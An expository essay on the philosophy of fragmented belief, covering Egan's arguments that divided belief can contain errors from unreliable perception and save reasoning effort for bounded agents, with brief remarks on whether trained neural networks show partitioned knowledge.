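# Fragmented Belief as a Sensible Design for Limited Minds, and Whether Trained Networks Share It

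## What a divided belief system is

In the philosophy of mind, an agent has fragmented beliefs when different bodies of belief, called fragments, guide its behaviour at different times or in different tasks. Each fragment is consistent within itself, but the fragments together need not be, as Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri explain in the essay collection *The fragmented mind*. An agent with a unified belief state instead has a single body of beliefs that guides everything it does.

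David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the idea of fragmentation in the 1980s, partly to make sense of people who contradict themselves or miss what follows from their own beliefs. The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation, though it may look like a defect, can also be a sensible design for a bounded agent, meaning one that has limited time, memory and computing power and forms beliefs in fallible ways. That description fits people, and it fits trained neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems, fairly well. One can therefore ask whether the networks' knowledge also comes in pieces, and whether it does so for the same reasons.

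### One map or several

The unified picture of belief is the default in much of philosophy. One popular metaphor for it, mentioned in Bendaña and Mandelbaum's *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), is a web that connects all of a person's beliefs and guides action as a whole. Another is Frank Ramsey's description of belief as a map by which we steer. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) sums up the assumption behind such metaphors by saying that a person's beliefs are "always on", meaning that a belief available to guide one action is available to guide all of them.

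Formal theories of belief build this assumption in. Some represent a person's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, all the ways things might be that the person has not ruled out. The person believes whatever is true in every world in the set. Others use a credence function, which gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1 for how confident the person is in it. Either way, a person has only one such set or function at a time, and a theorist has to appeal to it to explain anything the person does on purpose.

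On the fragmented picture, a person's beliefs are like an atlas, and the person steers by different pages on different occasions. Seth Yalcin proposed the atlas as an amendment to Ramsey's image of belief as a map. Lewis came to the idea through his own former beliefs that a street in Princeton ran east–west, that a railway there ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent the atlas as an "access table", which lists what information an agent can use in which circumstances.

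The same paper explains what "can use" means here by comparing two phone books. An ordinary phone book and a reverse phone book, which is sorted by number, contain the same listings. But someone who has a number and wants the name can find it at once in the reverse book, and would have to read hundreds of pages of the ordinary one. Human memory is often like this. Egan's example is a woman who cannot say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, yet answers "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. She knows the name for some purposes but not for others.

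A full description of a divided belief system includes what each fragment contains, which behaviour it guides, and which new information can change it. The time and place of a behaviour don't always determine which fragment guides it. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player who gives terrible advice about chess. In Egan's version, the man plays an expert game while sincerely giving bad advice to the people at the next board. He uses one set of beliefs about chess to choose his moves and another to give advice.

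### The power cut

A friend from graduate school gave Egan the clearest example of what fragmentation is supposed to explain. The friend is watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power goes out. Realizing that the film can't continue, the friend decides to check email instead, goes upstairs, and flips the switch on the computer. Nothing happens. Egan imagines the friend slapping their forehead and looking around in embarrassment to see if anyone noticed.

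Going upstairs was a deliberate act, and we normally explain such acts by citing a desire and a belief. In this case, the friend wanted to read email and believed that the computer would work. But the friend also seems to have believed that the house had no power, that the computer gets no power if the house has none, and that the computer needs power to run. Together, these beliefs entail that the computer will not work.

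A unified model can't account for all of this. If the three beliefs are true in every world in the friend's set, then the computer is dead in every one of those worlds too, and the trip upstairs makes no sense. Credences help only a little. If the friend is 95% confident of each belief, the probability that at least one is false is at most 15%. By the rules of probability, the friend must then be at least 85% confident that the computer is dead, and someone that confident would not go upstairs to read email.

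The friend already knew that computers run on electricity, and at almost any other time would have answered "Yeah, duh" if asked whether they need it. Someone who had never learned this would have been puzzled by the dead machine and would have come away knowing something new. The friend was embarrassed instead, which is how people react when they knew better.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that we can attribute fragmented beliefs to someone only if a change of belief cannot explain the discrepancy, and he points out that simple, unfragmented interpretations usually make for better explanations. A defender of the unified picture might say that the friend lost the belief on the stairs and got it back at the switch, but that would be a very odd change of belief. If someone stopped the friend halfway up and asked whether computers need electricity, the friend would presumably say yes.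 The question contains no evidence that they do, so it could not justify regaining a lost belief. It is more natural to think that the friend had the information all along and that the question brought it into use.

Egan thinks that the remaining way to save a single body of beliefs, which is to let it be inconsistent, hardly helps, and he seems right. On this view, the friend believes both that the computer will work and that it won't. This single body of beliefs would still have to guide everything the friend does, and it is hard even to say how a person should act to get what they want in a world where the computer both works and doesn't. The friend instead behaves in some circumstances in a way that is perfectly sensible for someone whose computer works, and in others in a way that is perfectly sensible for someone who knows that it can't. Each pattern fits a consistent view of the house,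 and the two views conflict.

This is easy to explain if the friend has two maps. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives the matching rule for rational choice: in a given condition, the agent should do whatever has the highest expected utility according to the credence function for that condition. For an agent with only one credence function, this is the standard rule. By this rule, going upstairs was reasonable given the map the friend was using, and the fault was that it was the wrong map or that something was missing from it.

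Egan describes what was missing in two ways. At one point he suggests that the map in use lacked the general knowledge that the television and the computer draw on the same power supply. Elsewhere he suggests that the map included this knowledge but the friend did not connect the news of the power cut to it, and so revised the beliefs about the television but not those about the computer. The remedies differ accordingly. On the first description, the friend needed to recall something already known. On the second, the friend needed to get better at updating, that is, at changing beliefs in response to new information, including its consequences.

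A standing worry is that if a theorist can posit a new fragment whenever behaviour changes, fragments will fit any behaviour and explain none of it. Egan and Elga and Rayo all acknowledge this danger and want limits on how finely a theorist can divide up circumstances. Norby goes further in *Against fragmentation*, holding that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't refer to anything psychological and makes our theories of belief neither more accurate nor more explanatory.

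The worry is fair, but appealing to a fragment can be justified if it predicts something new. If the friend was acting on a fragment in which the house still had power, the friend should also have reached for the light switch at the top of the stairs. If the friend instead fetched a torch and then tried the computer anyway, the explanation would start to look like a mere description of what happened.

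### Whether fragmentation is good, and whether that is why it exists

The power cut is evidence that human minds are fragmented. It is no evidence that this is a good thing, and it says nothing about how minds got that way. Three claims are easy to run together here:

- Minds are fragmented. This is a claim about how people (or animals, or machines) actually work, and behaviour like the friend's is evidence for it.
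- Being fragmented can be good for an agent with given limits. This is a design rationale: it says what a feature does for such an agent, and leaves open where the feature came from.
- Minds became fragmented because it is good for them. This is a claim about history, and it needs evidence about evolution or learning.

Fragmented beliefs might help the person who has them even if the fragmentation is a by-product of how brains happen to store things. Similarly, thick stone walls keep a house quiet, which is a good reason to want them, even if the builder used stone only because there was a quarry nearby.

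Egan argues that fragmentation can be good for agents with certain limits. He takes people to be fragmented already, and his argument doesn't depend on how they became so. It depends heavily on comparing the fragmented state an agent could be in with the unified state that the same agent, with its actual faults, would be in. An ideal reasoner with unlimited capacity and only well-founded beliefs may have nothing to gain from fragmentation. But suppose the evidence strongly supports some proposition. One agent is unified and believes the proposition is false. Another is split, with one fragment that accepts the proposition and one that suspends judgement. The split agent is responding better to the evidence, so a unified agent isn't always the more rational one.

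Philosophers disagree about how far the word "rational" applies to fragmented belief. Bendana (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, notes that if no rules of rationality apply across fragments, then having fragmented beliefs cannot be irrational, however badly the fragments clash. Either way, we can still ask the design question of whether an agent copes better with the world using one unified set of beliefs or several separate ones.

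Egan's work suggests that a divided belief system might be better than a unified one, partly because it can contain errors. An agent stuck with an unreliable way of forming beliefs can quarantine the results, using them as premises or guides to action only within a limited area. A false belief then leads to fewer other false beliefs and fewer mistaken actions.

Fragmentation can also save work. Elga and Rayo cite Christopher Cherniak, who pointed out that creatures with memories like ours constantly have to pick out the few relevant things they know, and do it quickly. They cannot search everything, so they need a small working store and some shortcuts for filling it. Different shortcuts will turn up different information in different situations, which can lead to problems like that of the friend on the stairs.

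A divided belief system can contain errors, which helps an agent with unreliable sources, and save work, which helps an agent with limited computing power. A slow agent with excellent sources would have reason to save work but little need to contain errors. An agent that gains computing power would have less need to save work, but it would still have reason to keep its beliefs divided if its sources were unreliable.

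### How developers train a neural network

A neural network acquires its knowledge through training rather than having it written in by hand. The network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, combines them and passes on a result. The strength of a connection between two units is a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, and its knowledge is somehow spread over them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes, so that it performs better, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts.

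A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training procedure. The developers start with random weights and feed in a passage of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every symbol (typically a word or part of one) that might come next. The training program then penalizes the model by the surprisal of the symbol that did come next, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that symbol. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The program averages the penalties over the passage, calculates how each weight contributed to them, and makes small changes to all the weights so that the passage becomes a little more probable.

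Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text for weeks or months, in a stage called pretraining. Afterwards they usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. These later stages matter a good deal to how a model behaves, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the methods of building modern AI as mostly harnessing what comes out of training a predictor on a very large body of data.

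The pretraining score compares each prediction with the text at hand and doesn't measure whether a model's outputs agree across contexts. Training still pushes the model somewhat towards agreement, because a fact it can use in many contexts improves many predictions. But the training texts contradict one another, and a model scores better if it continues a flat-earth pamphlet with flat-earth claims and a geology textbook with standard geology. This alone isn't fragmentation, since a novelist can write a convincing flat-earther without holding conflicting beliefs about the planet's shape. Contradictory output from a language model is therefore weaker evidence of divided knowledge than contradictory behaviour from a person would be.

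Comparing language models with people doesn't require settling whether the models have beliefs at all. Elga and Rayo's notion of accessible information concerns only what information an agent can use under which conditions, so they intend it to apply even to creatures with radically different inner workings. By analogy, a network has partitioned knowledge when information in it is available for some inputs or tasks but not for others where it is relevant. For instance, a model might state a fact when asked about it directly but ignore it when answering another question that depends on it.

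Finding such a partition would not show that it helps the network, or that training produced it because it helps. The partition may be a by-product of training text that presented the fact in only one kind of setting. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to vary the data, the tasks or the size of the network and see whether the partitions change.

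## Believing what one sees: Egan's argument from unreliable perception

People usually believe what they see without stopping to check it, and now and then what they see isn't there. Egan's *Seeing and Believing* (2008) starts from this combination and argues that it gives an agent a reason to keep its beliefs divided. As Egan restated it in 2021, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some of an agent's ways of forming beliefs, perception among them, produce belief at once, before any check.
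2. These mechanisms sometimes go wrong, and the agent is stuck with them.
3. In a unified agent, every belief can serve as a premise for any inference and guides every action it bears on.
4. A single perceptual error can therefore lead to many more false beliefs and many mistaken actions.
5. A fragmented agent can quarantine the perceptual belief, so that it guides only the few actions for which quick belief is worth the risk. Another fragment, which holds what the evidence supports, guides the rest.
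6. Such an agent can therefore be better off fragmented than unified.

Egan claims only that this happens in certain kinds of cases. Elga and Rayo think the 2008 paper also suggests a stronger claim, that creatures whose perception works anything like ours might hardly be able to manage without fragmentation.

The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates the argument. The figure consists of two parallel lines of equal length. The upper line ends in arrowheads and the lower in fins that open outwards, which make the lower line look longer. Suppose a museum visitor sees the figure for the first time and believes that the lower line is longer, but a label beside it gives both lengths as 60 centimetres. If the visitor's mind is unified, the false belief can serve as a premise in any of their reasoning, and it gives them a reason to think the label is wrong. They may then conclude that the museum is careless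 with its labels, and doubt the age that the next label gives for a meteorite. A visitor with fragmented beliefs might tell a friend that the lower line is longer and still trust the labels.

The lower line still looks longer after the visitor has measured both, but the visitor presumably no longer believes that it is. So the appearance alone is not evidence of fragmented belief. It would be better evidence if the visitor, ordering frames for the lines in a hurry after measuring them, still ordered a longer one for the lower line.

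### Whether people believe before they check

The argument works only if people believe what they perceive before checking it. Psychologists have tested a broader version of this idea, which also covers what people read and hear. They call it the Spinozan view, after Baruch Spinoza, who held that we accept an idea in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. René Descartes, by contrast, held that we can understand an idea before deciding whether to accept it.

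Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two views to two libraries. One library puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so a book without a tag is one that nobody has read yet. The other library tags only its fiction. This saves work if most of the books are nonfiction, but a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone tags it. One could find out which system a library uses by slipping a new novel onto the shelves, keeping the librarian too busy to tag it, and then asking what kind of book it is.

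Their first experiment did something similar with invented vocabulary. Thirty-five students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly about words in the Hopi language. A few seconds after most of the statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone sounded just after this word, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Without the tone, the students later correctly identified 55% of the true statements and 55% of the false ones. With it, they correctly identified 58% of the true statements but only 35% of the false ones.

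Many of the new errors were the kind Spinoza's view predicts. With the tone, students called 33% of the false statements true, up from 21%, while the share of true statements they called false fell from 22% to 17%. They don't seem to have been guessing "true" whenever they were unsure, because they called only 3% of previously unseen statements true and 8% false. Still, each student saw just two false statements with a tone, and the rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .067).

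In the second experiment, women watched videos of smiling men and learned, either just before or just after each one, whether the man was really happy. Distraction cut their correct identification of false smiles from 65% to 35%, but didn't hurt their identification of genuine ones. The women did no better when they knew in advance that a smile was false. Gilbert and colleagues infer that people can't easily adopt a sceptical attitude ahead of time. But the experiment had only 18 usable participants, each of whom saw only one distracting trial of each type, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the warning.

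In the third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged statements about it. They rejected false statements 75.5% of the time if they had speed-read them roughly ten seconds earlier, compared with 83.1% if they had not seen them before. Familiarity alone can't explain this, because when students had judged a false statement the first time, instead of just reading it, they did better on it the second time.

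These are errors on a quiz, but whether unchecked beliefs also guide decisions matters more for Egan's argument. *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested this directly. Participants played the part of a judge and read crime reports in which the colour of the ink marked some statements as false. Some also had to watch for the digit 5 among numbers moving across the screen. These readers recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when the false statements made it sound worse. Readers without the extra task recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively. A further experiment put readers under time pressure instead of giving them a second task, and false information affected how much they liked a college student.

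For a long time, many psychologists treated the matter as more or less settled. Marsh and Yang (2017) cite the crime reports as evidence that people automatically believe what they take in, even when they know the speaker is being untruthful. But in the studies of invented words, glarks and crimes, the participants had no background knowledge they could use to recognize a false statement, which may explain the results. They had only the label to go by or, with the glarks, a few facts learned minutes before.

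Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, therefore repeated the first experiment with real facts. Thirty-six students read 96 statements. Some were about things nearly everyone knows, such as whether soft soap is edible (the statement falsely said it is), and others were about things few people are sure of, such as whether toothpaste contains sulphur. As before, the word "true" or "false" followed each statement, and on half the trials a tone interrupted the reader. For false statements on unfamiliar matters, the interruption lowered correct answers from 55% to 45%, much as Gilbert's team would have expected. For false statements that clashed with firm knowledge, correct answers went from 83% to 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

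Richter and colleagues conclude that people quickly and routinely check what they read against what they know. But the four-point drop was in the direction the Spinozan view predicts and fairly close to significance, so it is safer to say that knowledge greatly weakens the effect than that it removes it. Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the Spinozan view. Participants judged only whether individual words were spelled correctly, but the words together formed simple true or false statements. When a statement was false, participants found it harder to answer "yes" about the spelling. They seem to have rejected the statement without meaning to, even though its truth was irrelevant to the task.

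Distrust also appears to speed up rejection. Richter's team describe an experiment by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein in which participants first learned to associate certain faces with false messages. When one of these faces was on the screen, a word like "hollow" helped them recognise its opposite, "full", more than it helped them recognise a synonym. The review *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation* collects such findings and argues that people also have successful ways of rejecting information spontaneously.

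The theory is still disputed. Steinberg notes that psychologists, neuroscientists and cognitive theorists have argued over it for several decades, and philosophers continue to build on it. For instance, Bongiorno (2021) uses it in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* to ask whether delusions are beliefs. It now seems too strong to claim that people believe everything they understand. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that distracted or hurried people tend to accept a statement when nothing they already know counts against it.

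Egan's argument needs only the weaker claim that some mechanisms sometimes produce unchecked beliefs. Sight is a good candidate, because we have no prior opinion about most of what we see. Someone who glimpses a dog lying in the road, for example, usually has no earlier belief about whether a dog is there, and so has no basis for rejecting the glimpse. But most of these experiments are about reading. Gilbert and colleagues argue that if we immediately believe what we see, we may well immediately believe what we read, and the experiments test the claim about reading more than the claim about sight.

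### What a quarantine is worth

A made-up example shows what an agent might gain by confining a belief. A woman walking past a cricket ground at dusk glimpses a ball flying at her head. Suppose glimpses like this are false one time in five. Ducking gains her 10 points if the ball is real and loses her 1 if it isn't. She could also use the belief in five other ways, such as complaining to the club or telling her neighbours to keep off the path. Each of these gains her 1 point if the ball is real and loses her 10 if it isn't.

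Many beliefs about danger have this asymmetry. Egan mentions the belief that a predator is nearby, which may be worth acting on even when the evidence is against it, because running from nothing does much less harm than ignoring a real predator.

The expected gain from ducking is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8. Each of the five other uses has an expected gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, for a total of −6.

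| What the walker does with the report | Ducking | Five other uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it for every purpose | 7.8 | −6 | 1.8 |
| Rejects it for every purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts it for ducking only | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Is 80% confident of it for every purpose | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |

If the walker must either accept the report everywhere or reject it everywhere, she should accept it. But she does far better by using it only for ducking. Each other use loses her 1.2 points on average, so this restriction matters more as the number of other uses grows. With seven other uses instead of five, accepting the report everywhere would leave her worse off than rejecting it everywhere.

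The last row of the table is a problem for the argument. A unified walker who is 80% confident that there is a ball will duck, because ducking is worth it whenever her confidence is above 1/11, or about 9%. She won't complain to the club, because that is worth it only above 10/11, or about 91%. She gets the full 7.8 points with a single credence function, without fragmentation. She can also adapt more easily. If she discovers a sixth use of the belief with the same payoffs as ducking, she will take it and gain another 7.8 points, while a fragmented walker whose quarantine allows only ducking will not.

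So unreliable perception justifies fragmentation only if the agent is also unable to hold a perceptual report at the right level of confidence. This is why the claim that perception produces belief at once matters so much to the argument. If the walker finds herself believing that a ball is coming, she will act as though she were certain, and she'll complain to the club as readily as she ducks.

There is a little evidence that people are sometimes in this position. When students in Gilbert and colleagues' first experiment wrongly called a false statement true, they took about 3.4 seconds to answer if a tone had interrupted them and about 4.0 seconds if it had not. If the interruption had left them in doubt, they would probably have taken longer to answer. But response time is an indirect measure of confidence, and nobody in these experiments could answer "probably".

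If a second, more careful fragment of the walker's mind can hold the report at the right confidence, it isn't obvious why her whole mind can't be 80% confident in it. The most likely answer is that what she sees changes one fragment at once and leaves the other alone. Egan argues on independent grounds that fragments must differ in which evidence changes them, because fragments that all took in the same evidence would grow more and more alike. The careful fragment might then have no opinion about the ball, or might take account of the glimpse later, along with the fact that such glimpses often mislead. The argument depends on this assumption about how the agent works, because having two fragments would be no help if the glimpse reached both with full force.

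### Other ways of limiting the damage

Suspending judgement is an obvious alternative to fragmentation when a source is unreliable. If that means doing nothing about the report until more is known, it earns the walker 0 points, because the ball arrives before she can learn more. If it means keeping an open mind but ducking to be safe, she is in effect the walker with 80% confidence. That is an excellent policy for anyone who can manage it. Richter and colleagues' results suggest that people who know enough about a subject can often at least avoid accepting a falsehood about it.

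The walker could also mark her beliefs by source. She would store "my eyes reported a ball" rather than "there was a ball", and decide each time how far to trust such reports. This too would earn her 7.8 points, provided that she still had the mark when she needed it and checked it. The mock judges in the 1993 experiments had a mark of this kind in the colour of the ink, but the false statements still influenced the sentences the busy judges gave.

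Marks also come in two kinds, and only the first is an alternative to fragmentation. A mark may be one more piece of information that the agent weighs within a single body of beliefs. Or it may prevent the agent from using a belief from a doubtful source as a premise outside a certain area. An agent with marks of the second kind already has fragmented beliefs.

Repairing the mechanism would be better still. If only one glimpse in twenty were false, each of the five other uses would have an expected gain of 0.45, and the walker would earn 11.7 points by believing what she sees for every use. She would earn only 9.45 if she used her glimpses just for ducking, so the quarantine would now lose her 2.25 points. How much a belief system should be divided therefore depends on how reliable its sources are, and a partition that once helped an agent can harm it when those sources improve.

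But repairs can be slow or demanding, and in perception they may take away the speed that makes the belief useful. Gilbert and colleagues remark that an organism that stopped to analyse every percept would probably not survive for long. Suppose the walker could check each glimpse perfectly, but only after the moment for ducking had passed. If she believed nothing until she had checked it, she would miss every chance to duck and earn 4 points from the other uses. If she believed her eyes at once when deciding whether to duck, but checked the belief before using it for anything else, she would earn 7.8 + 4 = 11.8 points.

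The quarantine in this last policy ends as soon as the check is done. A unified walker who believed her eyes completely could earn the same amount, as long as none of the five other occasions came up before the check. The advantage of dividing her beliefs therefore depends on how quickly she uses a new belief and on whether a correction would undo everything she had inferred in the meantime, which corrections often fail to do.

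### Sceptical conclusions kept in the seminar room

Egan's 2021 paper adds a case in which the doubtful belief comes from argument instead of perception. A philosophy class convinces a student that there is no causation, or that nobody should form beliefs by induction (expecting the future to resemble the past). After class the student plays billiards, which requires expecting the balls to behave as they have before. Egan suggests that it may be rational for the student to fragment, keeping both the sceptical belief, which guides what the student says in class, and the ordinary beliefs, which guide how the student plays.

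In the case of the ball, the walker quarantines a belief because the evidence for it is weak, whereas the student may have found a very good argument for scepticism and quarantines the conclusion because it is impossible to live by. Egan generally thinks it better for a well-supported belief to be available for more purposes. He credits the philosopher Carolina Flores with pointing out that sceptical beliefs may be an exception, at least from a practical point of view.

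Suppose a unified student is 90% confident that the past is no guide to the future. If that is right, no shot is a better bet than any other, so the student's choice of shot depends only on the remaining 10% confidence that the past is a guide. The student therefore plays exactly as an ordinary player would. As with the ball, a single body of beliefs works well enough if it contains the right degrees of confidence.

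This reply doesn't help a student who is completely convinced, or one who, like the student Egan has in mind, can't think about the sceptical conclusion without losing the ability to deliberate. Someone who is certain that there are no reasons to do anything has no reasons to weigh when choosing a shot at billiards. So this case also depends on a psychological limitation, and it is unclear how many students have it. People often defend a view in a seminar to see how far it will go, without believing it, much as a barrister can defend a client without believing the client's story. A student who does that and then plays billiards doesn't have fragmented beliefs about induction.

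### Rational, or only useful

Fragmented beliefs could benefit the walker without being rational. Some beliefs are useful even though they go beyond the evidence. One of Egan's examples is an overly optimistic view of one's own abilities, which may on balance be beneficial to act on. Philosophers therefore distinguish practical rationality, which is about serving one's goals, from epistemic rationality, which is about fitting one's beliefs to the evidence.

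Egan calls a fragmented agent more rational partly on epistemic grounds, because one of its fragments may fit the evidence when its unified state would not. That seems to be an improvement even without scoring the two states. But Egan leaves open whether the general standard for comparing fragmented states with one another is practical or epistemic.

One can accept all this and still deny that the fragmented state is rational, because the best state an agent can get into may still be irrational. Some philosophers hold that failing to respond to reasons one has is always somewhat irrational, even when the structure of one's mind keeps those reasons out of reach. The walker knows that one glimpse in five is false, which is a reason not to be certain about the ball, but the fragment that makes her duck does not reflect that reason. On this view she is a little irrational when she ducks, although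 she can't help it and is better off for it.

That seems right, and the table supports it. The walker who quarantines the report and the walker who is 80% confident of it do the same things and earn the same 7.8 points. But only the second has responded to everything she knows, so she must be more rational for some reason other than success. The first walker still compares well with one who believes the report for every purpose. Irrationality comes in degrees, so fragmentation can make an agent more rational than it would otherwise be and still leave it short of full rationality.

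Other philosophers object to the standard instead. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that a well-functioning system can contain inconsistencies, because it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent set of beliefs than to force the whole system to be consistent. *Fragmentation and the preface paradox* defends consistency by appealing to fragments. In the paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but also writes in the preface that at least one is false, because she knows that almost all books contain mistakes. Each belief looks rational, but they can't all be true. The paper proposes dropping the assumption that her beliefs form a single whole, so that rational belief and consistency no longer conflict.

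If consistency is required only within a fragment, the walker who keeps the report in a separate fragment has broken no rule of consistency. But this doesn't answer the complaint about reasons, because the fragment that guides her ducking may be consistent and still contain more certainty about the ball than her evidence allows.

The verdict may also change once an agent notices the clash. Egan calls resolving a discovered inconsistency defragmentation, and thinks some ways of doing it are clearly better than others. Inferring everything, as classical logic permits from a contradiction, would be terrible. It seems much better to compare the evidence for the conflicting beliefs and drop the one with weaker support. The museum visitor can do this with a ruler in under a minute, and then has no good reason to keep believing in some contexts that the lower line is longer. The walker, however,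 will pass the cricket ground again at dusk tomorrow, and her eyes will be no more reliable. She can drop today's false belief once she has checked it, but she still needs a way to keep tomorrow's false belief from reaching the club secretary.

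## Two cities: how division makes updating cheaper

An agent whose vision was always accurate wouldn't need the walker's quarantine, but it might still do better with divided beliefs, because using everything one knows takes time. Egan's example is a driver who knows both Baltimore and New Brunswick, a smaller city in New Jersey. When driving around one city, the driver doesn't need beliefs about the layout of the other. Since processing power is limited, Egan thinks the driver does pretty well if each set of beliefs is available only in its own city. A driver who can use each set only in the other city does very badly.

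The driver's beliefs about the two cities can all be true and consistent with each other, so the example is purely about saving effort. The driver may not need fragmented beliefs at all, only a good way of looking things up.

### Finding, checking and carrying through

Dividing beliefs could save the driver work in finding the relevant beliefs, checking their consistency, and working out the consequences of new information.

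Suppose the driver has 10,000 beliefs and wants the one about which lane to take for the harbour tunnel. If the beliefs are in no order, the search takes about 5,000 steps on average. If they are in 100 labelled groups of 100, the driver can read the labels and search only the right group, which takes at most 200 steps. Cherniak argued in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983) that people need compartments in memory for much the same reason. But labels alone are enough to shorten the search. The driver could keep a single consistent body of beliefs, sorted by city, and consult whichever part was needed.

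Comparing beliefs in pairs is not enough to check them for consistency. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, imagines believing that one country is hot and another is cold, and then learning that the two have very similar climates. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but the three together are not. Thirty beliefs form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three, and more than a billion groups of all sizes. Dividing them into three separate sets of ten leaves only about 3,000 groups, but checking each set separately would miss any conflict between sets.

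The effort that matters most in updating is carrying new information through to the other beliefs it affects. Learning that a bridge in Baltimore has closed may change the best route, the arrival time and the plan for lunch. On Elga and Rayo's model, someone who works out a logical consequence makes it available in every fragment at once. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), Egan calls this "super demanding" and suggests people might instead get more credit the more widely their updates spread.

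### A billion numbers or three thousand

Thirty true-or-false propositions, ten each about Baltimore, New Brunswick and the car, have 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible combinations of truth values. A complete probability table has an entry for each combination, and the entries add up to 1. Three separate tables, one for each topic, have 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 entries in all, about 350,000 times fewer.

When the driver learns that the bridge has closed, the standard way to update is to set every entry in which the bridge is open to zero and scale up the others until they sum to 1 again. At a million entries per second, this takes about 18 minutes with the complete table. With the separate tables, the driver only has to go through the 1,024 entries about Baltimore, which takes a thousandth of a second. The gap widens quickly as propositions are added. Sixty propositions need more than 10¹⁸ entries in a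 single table, but only 6,144 in six tables of ten propositions each.

If the three subjects are independent of one another, the small tables lose no information. Suppose the bridge is closed with probability 0.2, a certain car park in New Brunswick is full with probability 0.5, and the car has a flat tyre with probability 0.1. The probability of all three is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the driver can calculate every other entry of the complete table the same way. The driver therefore still has a single, coherent credence function, stored compactly, and gets the whole saving without being fragmented in any interesting sense.

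### How hard exact reasoning is

The complete table is a weak comparison, because no sensible agent would use one. A Bayesian network represents the same kind of information more compactly by recording which propositions depend directly on which others. If each of the 30 propositions depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

These numbers take little memory to store, but computing answers from them may take a long time. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) notes that exact inference in networks of this general kind is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that finding solutions to such problems is sometimes much harder than checking them (that P ≠ NP), although nobody has proved it. If they are right, the running time of any exact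 method grows, on some networks, faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

People don't need exact answers. A driver could imagine a thousand ways the day might go, drawn according to the network's probabilities, and count how often the bridge is closed. That would usually give the probability to within about three percentage points, whether the network had 30 propositions or 3,000. The method becomes slow when the driver has a lot of evidence, because only the scenarios that match the evidence count. Suppose the driver has observed 20 independent things, each of which had a 50% chance of happening. Only about one scenario in a million will match all 20, so getting a thousand matches will take about a billion tries, which is as much work as going through the complete table.

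Better sampling methods exist, but none can be fast and accurate in every case if P ≠ NP. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) report that it is NP-hard even to approximate the probability of one proposition given one piece of evidence. This result covers networks whose probabilities can be arbitrarily close to 0, so it doesn't rule out fast approximation in networks where nothing is nearly certain.

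In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij show that it isn't enough to reply to such results, as cognitive scientists sometimes do, that the mind only approximates ideal probabilistic reasoning. Finding the most probable combination of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, given some evidence, is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination that is nearly as probable. The quick approximate methods that exist work well only on certain inputs, so someone who says that the mind approximates still has to say what is special about the inputs it gets.

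Replacing probabilities with plain yes-or-no beliefs doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose an agent revises a set of sentences after learning a new one, and we want to know whether it should then believe some further sentence. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) reports that Eiter and Gottlob showed in 1992 that this question is Π₂ᴾ-complete for classical methods of revision, which puts it a level above NP. Even a computer that could settle any NP question in a single step would, as far as anyone knows, sometimes need an impractical amount of time to answer it. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) gives a somewhat lower level, Δ₂ᴾ, for several methods of revising beliefs many times in succession. The same hypothetical computer could answer the question for these methods in a practical amount of time, but no real computer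 is known to be able to do so in every case.

*Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* describes an easy case that Eiter and Gottlob found. Some methods of revision are fast if the new information is short and all the sentences are Horn formulas, which are essentially rules of the form "if this and this, then that". But the revised beliefs may no longer be Horn formulas, so the next revision may be hard again. A computer can check a set of Horn formulas for consistency very quickly, but Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, found that for most restricted theories of this sort it is intractable even to estimate how many combinations of true and false would satisfy them. If an agent measures a proposition's probability by the share of these combinations in which it is true, the agent may quickly see that its beliefs are consistent but have no quick way to tell how probable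 they make another proposition.

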